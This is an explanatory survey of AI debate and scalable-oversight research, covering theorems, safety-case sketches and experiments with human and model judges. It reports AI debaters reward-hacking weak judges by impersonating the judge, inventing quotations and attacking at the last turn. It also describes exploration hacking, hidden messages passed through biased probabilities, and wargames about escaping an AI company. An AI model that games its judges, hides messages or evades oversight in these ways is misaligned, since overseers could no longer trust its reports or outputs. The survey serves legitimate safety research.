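In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes, who had discovered obfuscated arguments with Christiano, praised the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about how serious the problem is. Barnes pointed out that anyone can block obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be one. The hard part is accepting long, delicate arguments from a debater who could find a flaw if there were one. An Alice who knows the contents of a thousand crates is such a debater, but the rules treat her as if she were guessing. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Neither knows how often true claims have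 stable arguments in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist wherever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but a judge then has to be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models, and that Bob should be able to read Alice's context or her internal reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, the guarantee no longer holds.

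### Making honesty the best reply to everything

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning probabilities depend on how Alice lies. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 removes this dependence for the same class of problems:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must support her main answer, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to wrong answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses.
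3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues with that one.
4. At the last level, the judge checks the remaining claim directly.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If Alice is lying about the majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 don't, and Bob has at least about a 26% chance of picking one of those. If she says that only 50 do, a single paper that doesn't would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as 2%. With $\rho$ set to 4, Alice loses as soon as she presents an argument this delicate.

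The same method works for other ways of combining subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1. Among all such weightings he takes the one with the smallest total, which complexity theorists call the fractional block sensitivity. It equals the smallest $\rho$ for which the argument is stable. If Alice's main answer is false, correcting her false answers would overturn her conclusion, so those answers weigh at least 1 together. Since Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weight,

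$$\Pr[\text{Bob picks a false answer}]\ge\frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\ge\frac1\rho$$

Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, and doesn't have to know which answers are false. His best strategy is the same whatever Alice does, and an honest Alice with a stable argument wins every time, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both. The guarantee also applies to each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

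However, a single debate may provide only a weak signal. Over $d$ levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, a judge would need about 4,700 debates to be 99% sure of catching a liar. This is still much less work than checking all 9.5 billion final claims in a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it can consult human judgement only by asking questions. Such protocols therefore still cannot handle long mathematical proofs, where a single wrong step can ruin the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the rest.

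### Replacing the second debater with a proof

All these protocols need two debaters of similar ability, at least one of whom has a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this requirement unrealistic. They let the verifier question a single prover instead, as Guan and colleagues do in their rewinding method.

The prover lists every question that the task would require a person to answer, along with the answers, and the verifier checks a small sample. As with rewinding, the task has to be robust to a small share of wrong answers. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, the prover must falsify more than 1% to produce a false result, and 300 random checks would miss all of the false answers less than 5% of the time.

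When later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest prover could change an earlier answer to suit whichever later question the verifier checks. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send checksums at the start. These are short strings computed from the lists of answers, and they stop the prover from switching to a different list later. One version of the protocol is secure against any prover, but needs more human answers when there are more layers of dependent questions. Another doesn't need these extra answers, but is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

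The main limitation of using one prover is that the method can't cover every task. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can efficiently verify all computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for such tasks that needs only one query, but it works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has such a formula for human judgement.

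Li and colleagues point out that robustness is also a special case of the stability that debate requires. Removing the second debater therefore doesn't make delicate arguments checkable. It also requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can choose how to split a claim as they go.

### A safety case built on debate

A theorem about a game is only one part of an argument that a real system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the other parts the argument would need. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developer wants to use it. In this one, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research, and the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent runs in an offline data centre for about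 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the global equilibrium of the game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that many errors.

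Exploration hacking is the main threat to the first claim. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide. Training would then appear to have settled even though better strategies remained. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

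For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and has people judge all of them. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are true. Stability and the theorems about obfuscation are relevant to the first requirement. The second depends on human judges, whose random errors should average out but whose shared biases won't. Irving conceded in the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen that such biases can make even the full procedure unsafe. He was particularly worried about AI systems that do safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

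The third claim relies on continued training. The company keeps using debate to score the agent's work and regularly retrains the agent, so new kinds of task can't change its behaviour for long.

The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings. An agent that takes 10,000 steps with an error rate of 1% gets 100 of them wrong, and these might be the steps where an error does the most harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible effect, and rely on the offline data centre and regular resets to limit the damage. They don't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind today.

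### Whether training finds the honest strategy

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, published in November 2026, challenges the first of those four claims on the grounds that a winning honest strategy may exist without the debaters ever learning it. In the paper's model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions and don't know in advance how the judge responds to arguments. They see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers.

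In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and the first debater can open with either of two arguments. One is decisive, so the judge gives the true answer whatever the second debater says. The other is weak, and the judge adopts the second debater's reply. The first debater may start with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens one time in four if it chooses both at random. If the second debater then agrees, the first wins the round and has no reason to change, so the pair can keep giving the wrong answer forever.

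If the second debater aims only to limit its worst-case losses, it has no reason to prefer objecting, because in the worst case its opponent always has a decisive argument and every strategy is equally good. The paper proposes penalising the second debater only for losing rounds that it could have won. That debater then objects whenever an objection could succeed, and the expected number of mistakes in the example is at most 1.5, however many rounds the debaters play.

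This remedy isn't enough in another example, where opposed debaters may be wrong half the time while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. The paper suggests that developers consider training debaters to cooperate. However, its cooperating debaters both want to learn the truth, and a developer who could assume that would have little need for debate.

The result about unreliable judges is more worrying, because it applies even to cooperating debaters. If they would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some kinds of judge that give $k$ wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $d \times k$. The error rate may stay far above the rate of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, it eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels. These examples are artificial, so they show that such failures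 are possible but not how often they would occur in practice.

### What a true verdict leaves open

Even if training succeeds and every verdict is correct, a debater can use its choice of evidence to influence what the judge believes about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can win with many different pieces of true evidence. She chooses those suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict about safety but also forms a belief about blame that nobody in the debate examined.

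The paper proves that this can happen in the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. Alice has a hidden message, a single yes or no. At every step she states a probability slightly above her honest one if the message is yes, and slightly below it if the message is no. If each change is small enough, Bob has no grounds to object and her chance of winning hardly falls. But the changes are all in the same direction, so information about the message builds up in the transcript as the debate gets longer.

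For $K=1$, the paper's proof that Alice is safe from objections covers only changes of less than about 0.04 percentage points. A signal that small would take on the order of millions of steps to become clear. Biased selection of evidence, as in the bridge example, seems the greater danger in practice, and the theorem doesn't measure it.

The paper's partial remedy lets Bob object to a pattern as well as to a single step. He can point out that Alice's recent probabilities have all erred in the same direction, and the judge then checks their average error. Over a window of 100 steps, this detects biases about ten times smaller than a check of one step could. The judge must do more work, and the remedy limits only this one way of passing a message. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their safety case, where asking whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss one whose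 claims are all true but subtly misleading.

### Yudkowsky, Irving and the need for experiments

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. gustaf (2026) published the text in *Transcript*. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, aligning AI systems far more capable than people, was probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

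Yudkowsky's claim is about whether institutions can handle the task, so a better debate protocol wouldn't settle this dispute. Irving, Buhl and colleagues don't treat the problem as solved in their safety case either. They argue that steady progress on the missing pieces is possible and worthwhile, even if AI companies leave most alignment research to AI systems.

Irving and Barnes agree that experiments are now a priority. Barnes wants well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and would measure success by whether they reach the right answer almost every time. Barnes considers beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin too low a standard. Irving said the experiments since Barnes's human debates had mostly been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

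## Debate tested with human and AI judges

Experiments on debate since 2022, first with human debaters and later with language models, address three questions: whether reading a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict, whether using the verdicts as a training reward makes the debaters' answers more accurate, and whether these benefits persist when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. A good result on one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a judge may do well with debaters not trained to win, then do badly once training has taught them which arguments mislead that judge.

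### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates, with people as debaters and judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither version made the judges more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge and found that debate between skilled humans worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did not have this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. A year later Khan and colleagues found that debate between AI models did help judges who couldn't see the passage. Judges also did better when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

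Hiding the passage from the judge gives debate an advantage that may have little to do with exposing lies. Suppose the question is whether a character left the house before the fire. The honest debater quotes the sentence in which she leaves, which the judge could have looked up if given the passage. Because the debater is supplying missing text, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a judge can follow an argument that would be difficult even with the passage in hand.

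Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything but was a weaker model than the debaters. They compared debate with consultancy and with direct question-answering, in which the judge answers alone. On these tasks, debate beat consultancy by less and did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

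### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In most of these studies, the experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that judges were less accurate with such a consultant than with debate, and that many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

A real model wouldn't be wrong half the time, as the consultant was in the older studies. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one of these studies believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it did so whether or not the consultant was right, it would be correct in 90% of the cases where the consultant argued for the true answer and 10% of the cases where it argued for a false one. That averages 50%, which is no better than chance. If the consultant instead chose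 its own answer and was right in 80% of cases, the same judge would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. Part of debate's lead over consultancy in the older studies may therefore come from how often the experimenters made the consultant argue for a false answer.

In open consultancy, the consultant picks an answer and defends it. This is a fairer comparison and closer to how people use AI models. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight protocols, which leaves no common basis for comparing the protocols.

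### A critic that knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared debate with a baseline called open consultancy, without hidden texts or forced lies. In debate, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program can check.

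Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on correct and on incorrect solutions and averages the two. They did not use plain accuracy because it favors a judge that approves everything when the proposer is usually right. With a proposer that is right 74% of the time, such a judge is 74% accurate but never catches a mistake. Its macro-F1 is only 0.43, the average of about 0.85 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones.

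| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

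With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points, though still significant. In the three successful pairings, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve wrong solutions, without making it reject many more correct ones. Reducing wrong approvals is the more useful improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed work.

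Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debaters and judges, and debate helped in three. The debaters could solve more problems than the judge in all five, so a more capable debater wasn't enough. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling solutions apart. The judges also did much less checking of their own once the critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two, it is unclear from these results which condition matters more.

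Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which suggests that getting a second opinion helped these judges more than following an argument did. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about this work, objected that the setup sounded like a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The reply conceded that the game was not adversarial, because the critic is free to agree. The experiment shows that a good critic helps a weaker judge, but it did not test a critic that gains by misleading the judge.

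Suitable test questions are also scarce. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels in several datasets were often wrong, which makes those datasets unusable for testing whether a judge picks the correct answer. It also reports that current models had already mastered other datasets.

### Human judges and AI judges on the same questions

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues went back to assigning debaters their positions, but measured what each judge believed beforehand. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned them, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. The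 judges picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people, across five experiments, and more than 75,000 from language models.

| Judge | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
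| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is statistically significant, but its size is partly due to chance. The people in the debate group happened to start below 50% accuracy, so answering at random the second time would have raised them to about 50%. Measured from that baseline, their accuracy rose by 7.6 points rather than 16. Judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were also more accurate. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the pooled debate groups.

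The AI judges are hard to compare with the human judges because they had probably seen most of these facts in training. They began at around 85% accuracy, which left little room for improvement. The researchers tried to simulate mistaken humans by instructing the models to hold a false belief about the technology. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than unpersuaded by the debate. The clearest evidence against automated judges comes from Gemma, a small open model that did no better than chance after reading the debates, even though it had not been assigned a false belief.

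Irving and colleagues had proposed panels of judges as a remedy for individual error, and tests of these panels gave a similarly split result. When the researchers combined people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. No voting scheme significantly helped the AI judges, and in panels made up of copies of one model, discussion tended to favour the wrong side. After debates before three such judges, a judge who alone held the correct general belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while one who alone held the false belief adopted the right answer in only 17.7%. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but these panels also had varied personas, so the cause of the gain is uncertain.

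### When the debaters are much stronger

Debate is meant for judges who are less able than the debaters, but it can fail to help when the gap is too small or too large. Carro and colleagues point out that in the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' own study loosely fit this pattern, but the human judges benefited from debate even though they were presumably the furthest behind Opus 4.5 in knowledge of the topics.

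Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap. They rated models separately as overseers and as adversaries, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the adversary $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its adversary wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise roughly in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

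One study covered four games. In debate, two models argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third model judged. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

| Game | The adversary's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Adversary's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade the judge | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to expel | Rises faster | Rises |
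| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden flaw past a reviewer | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Rises | Roughly flat |

The debate row describes results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on the fourth neither side improved much. Engels and colleagues find this promising, since a better judge decides better while a more capable debater is no harder to resist. However, the debaters were ordinary models following a prompt. Their flat line shows that general progress hadn't made models better at swaying these judges, but it doesn't show how persuasive a model could become if training rewarded it for swaying them.

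Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of overseers could close a large gap. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. More steps mean smaller gaps, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that a game favours the overseer so much that it would be 400 points ahead of an equally capable adversary. If skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability, their formulas give:

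| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work best here, and adding more lowers the chance of success. In a game that favours neither side, even a second step lowers it, from 9% to 6%. In Engels and colleagues' numerical examples, the chance of success was below 52% when the strongest model was 400 points ahead, and lower still for larger gaps. Debate did best of the four games, but a roughly even chance of catching a deceptive model is far below what a safety case would need.

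### Training debaters to win

Training is a harder test of a judge than any of these experiments, because it reinforces whatever the judge approves, including errors the judge overlooks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's oversights instead of doing the task better.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model on QuALITY questions by having it debate copies of itself. Judges became four percentage points more accurate, and the researchers found no significant gain from training consultants. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment could measure whether training improved the arguments but not whether a model trained this way gives better answers of its own.

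Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) looks at the answers, using a cheap imitation of training. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers then asked which solution would come out on top if they drew $n$ of the $N$ solutions at random, with replacement, and kept the one the judge liked best. The solution in place $r$, counting from the worst, wins with probability

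$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 possible solutions, the judge's favourite wins 18% of the time with ten draws, compared with 2% with one. Increasing the number of draws, $n$, therefore acts like more training. The same method strengthens the critic by favouring the critiques that count most against a solution.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for solutions the judge preferred made them less accurate in programming and formal proof, because its favourites were often wrong. Adding a critic countered this. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques worked no better, within the margin of error, than using an ordinary one, so the critic's skill at winning didn't seem to matter on these problems. Rebuttals raised accuracy further in programming and logic but lowered it in formal proof. The sample is small, and unlike real training, selection among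 50 ready-made solutions can't find a trick that works on every question.

### Reinforcement learning with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used full reinforcement learning to train a model to debate. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learns both roles. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays unchanged during training and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

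In the baseline, Alice faced the judge alone. Her reward kept rising, while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob in the game, Alice stopped using these tricks in her solutions, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Her accuracy stayed near its peak, and that peak was slightly higher than without Bob.

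| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate reached 74.7% accuracy, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge (72.6%) and the correct answers (77.3%). The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to stable accuracy during training. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

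They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge approves $a$ correct and $b$ incorrect solutions, and rejects $c$ correct and $d$ incorrect ones. For example, given 70 correct and 30 incorrect solutions, a judge that approves 65 of the correct ones and 20 of the incorrect ones is 75% accurate, with an MCC of 0.34. If Alice's tricks lead it to approve 69 correct and 28 incorrect solutions, its accuracy falls only to 71%, but its MCC falls to 0.14. The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline and held up much longer with debate.

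Some of that delay may be due to slower learning overall. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so she might have learned tricks more slowly too. Slower learning would not so easily explain the different character of her late solutions or the higher peak. The averages come from three baseline runs and four debate runs, with a single run on correct answers for comparison.

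Bob also caused problems in early runs, when he could write as much as he liked and soon won almost every debate with long critiques that impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words, which left him little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrain the players. Telling Bob to be honest didn't help either. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded and instead picked at ambiguous wording in the problems, just as he did when told to attack.

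To study a wider gap, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Alice hacked this judge very quickly when she argued alone. Adding Bob slowed the hacking, and a third turn in which Alice answered Bob slowed it further, bringing her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. The third turn had made no difference with the normal judge. With the weakened judge, it drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics, but it didn't make the debate more honest. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice replied in capital letters and accused him in turn.

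Another test suggests a limit to how much critics can help a judge like this. The researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob when the judge reached the correct verdict. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too erratic for Bob to learn from, or that its initial verdict was too hard to change.

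### Spurious critiques

Wells and colleagues, whose experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, saw a starker form of this problem in the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B debaters on mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge came to reject more and more correct solutions. When the debate had extra turns, the critic would first say that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

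The proposer's solutions nevertheless kept improving. In both the short and the long debates, its final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers. A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still reward good work, as long as it rejects wrong solutions even more often. A developer who only wants the solutions might accept such a judge, but could not rely on its verdicts to decide whether a particular solution is right.

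Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had shortened its reasoning to give it something to learn. The word limit may matter as much as the difficulty, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated the game when it had no word limit.

Google DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia's tests, an ordinary critic did as well as an optimised one. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, debates against a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings could be true if a fixed critic is good enough until the proposer learns to get past it, and if learning that takes more training than choosing among 50 solutions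 can imitate.

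## The original prover-verifier game

In most of the debate experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters learned, so they had time to find its weaknesses. A prover-verifier game trains the checker too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game, with one small neural network as the prover and another as the verifier. Irving and colleagues had hoped that an opponent would keep each debater honest, while Anil and colleagues were more interested in whether training could produce a method of checking that would keep working against other provers.

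### A prover that always argues for "yes"

The simplest version deals with yes-or-no questions:

1. The prover sees an input, such as an image. The verifier may be able to examine only part of it.
2. The prover sends the verifier one message.
3. The verifier states a probability that the answer is yes.

The prover defends the same answer every time, whatever the truth. If that answer is yes, the prover does better the more probability the verifier gives to yes. The verifier does better the more probability it gives to the true answer. Anil and colleagues write both aims as losses, which the networks try to make small:

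$$L_{\text{verifier}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\right]\qquad L_{\text{prover}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1\mid x,z)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ is the message, and $y$ is the true answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. $p_v$ is the probability the verifier assigns to an answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs.

When the true answer is yes, both networks benefit if the verifier accepts, but when it is no, the prover gains only if the verifier makes a mistake. The verifier therefore can't learn anything from a bare assertion that the answer is yes, because the prover would make it in either case. Instead, the verifier has to learn to look for evidence that the prover can supply only when the answer is yes. For example, if the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign, the evidence could be the plus sign's position, which the verifier can check.

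Anil and colleagues want a verifier that is complete and sound with no allowance for error.

The verifier's loss is computed using the true answer, so the developer needs questions with known answers. Debate doesn't need these, because the judge's verdict supplies the reward. This makes the prover-verifier game harder to apply to tasks that nobody can score, unless a verifier trained on questions with known answers also works on those tasks.

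### Why the verifier should commit first

The prover always sends its message before the verifier answers, but either network could be the first to commit to a strategy. A small example, adapted from one of Anil and colleagues' proofs, shows why the order of commitment matters. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier, which sees only the message, must decide whether the input is 1. The prover can send either the true input or a blank. Suppose the verifier never gives any answer more than 99% probability. The table shows average losses in bits (lower is better), with the prover's loss first.

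| | Verifier accepts only "1" | Verifier always says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Prover reveals the input** | 3.33, 0.01 | 1, 1 |
| **Prover always sends a blank** | 6.64, 3.33 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the prover commits first. If it reveals the input, the verifier responds by accepting only "1", and the prover's loss is 3.33. If it always sends a blank, the verifier's best response is to say 50%, and the prover's loss is 1. The prover therefore sends blanks, and the verifier learns nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood the zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that people can't tell what is true. The failure depends on the logarithm in the loss, which heavily penalizes the prover for one confident rejection. If the prover were scored by its acceptance rate instead, it would average 50% either way and have no reason to prefer blanks.

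If the verifier commits first to accepting only "1", the prover's best reply is to reveal the input, because its loss is then 3.33 instead of 6.64. The verifier therefore chooses to check, since its own loss is then 0.01, compared with 1 if it had committed to guessing.

If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, there are two equilibria. In one, the prover reveals the input and the verifier checks the message. In the other, the prover sends blank messages and the verifier ignores them. Neither player can escape this bad equilibrium alone, since revealing the input doesn't help while the verifier ignores messages, and checking messages doesn't help while they are all blank.

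When the verifier sees the question also matters. If it can choose its strategy after seeing the question, it can adopt the rule "always say yes" when the answer is yes, and never learn to check anything. Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight possible orders.

| Order | Does equilibrium give a complete and sound verifier? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the question (two orders) | Always | Nothing |
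| Both commit together, then see the question | Sometimes | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then they see the question | No guarantee | The prover floods the zone |
| Verifier sees the question before committing (four orders) | No guarantee | The verifier memorises the answer |

The proof for the two good orders assumes that a perfect checker is among the verifier's available strategies. If the verifier commits to that checker, the prover's best reply is to supply valid evidence whenever it can, and the verifier's loss is zero. Any flawed checker has an input on which some prover could fool it or no prover could convince it, so the verifier's loss would be above zero. A verifier that anticipates the prover's reply therefore chooses the perfect checker. The theorem does not apply if the verifier network is too small to represent such a checker, or if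 none exists.

### Two small tasks

Anil and colleagues first trained networks on a larger version of the blank-message game. They call it the binary erasure channel, after a model of a communication line that either delivers each bit intact or loses it. The prover had 16 possible messages, 14 of which were blanks that it could send for either input.

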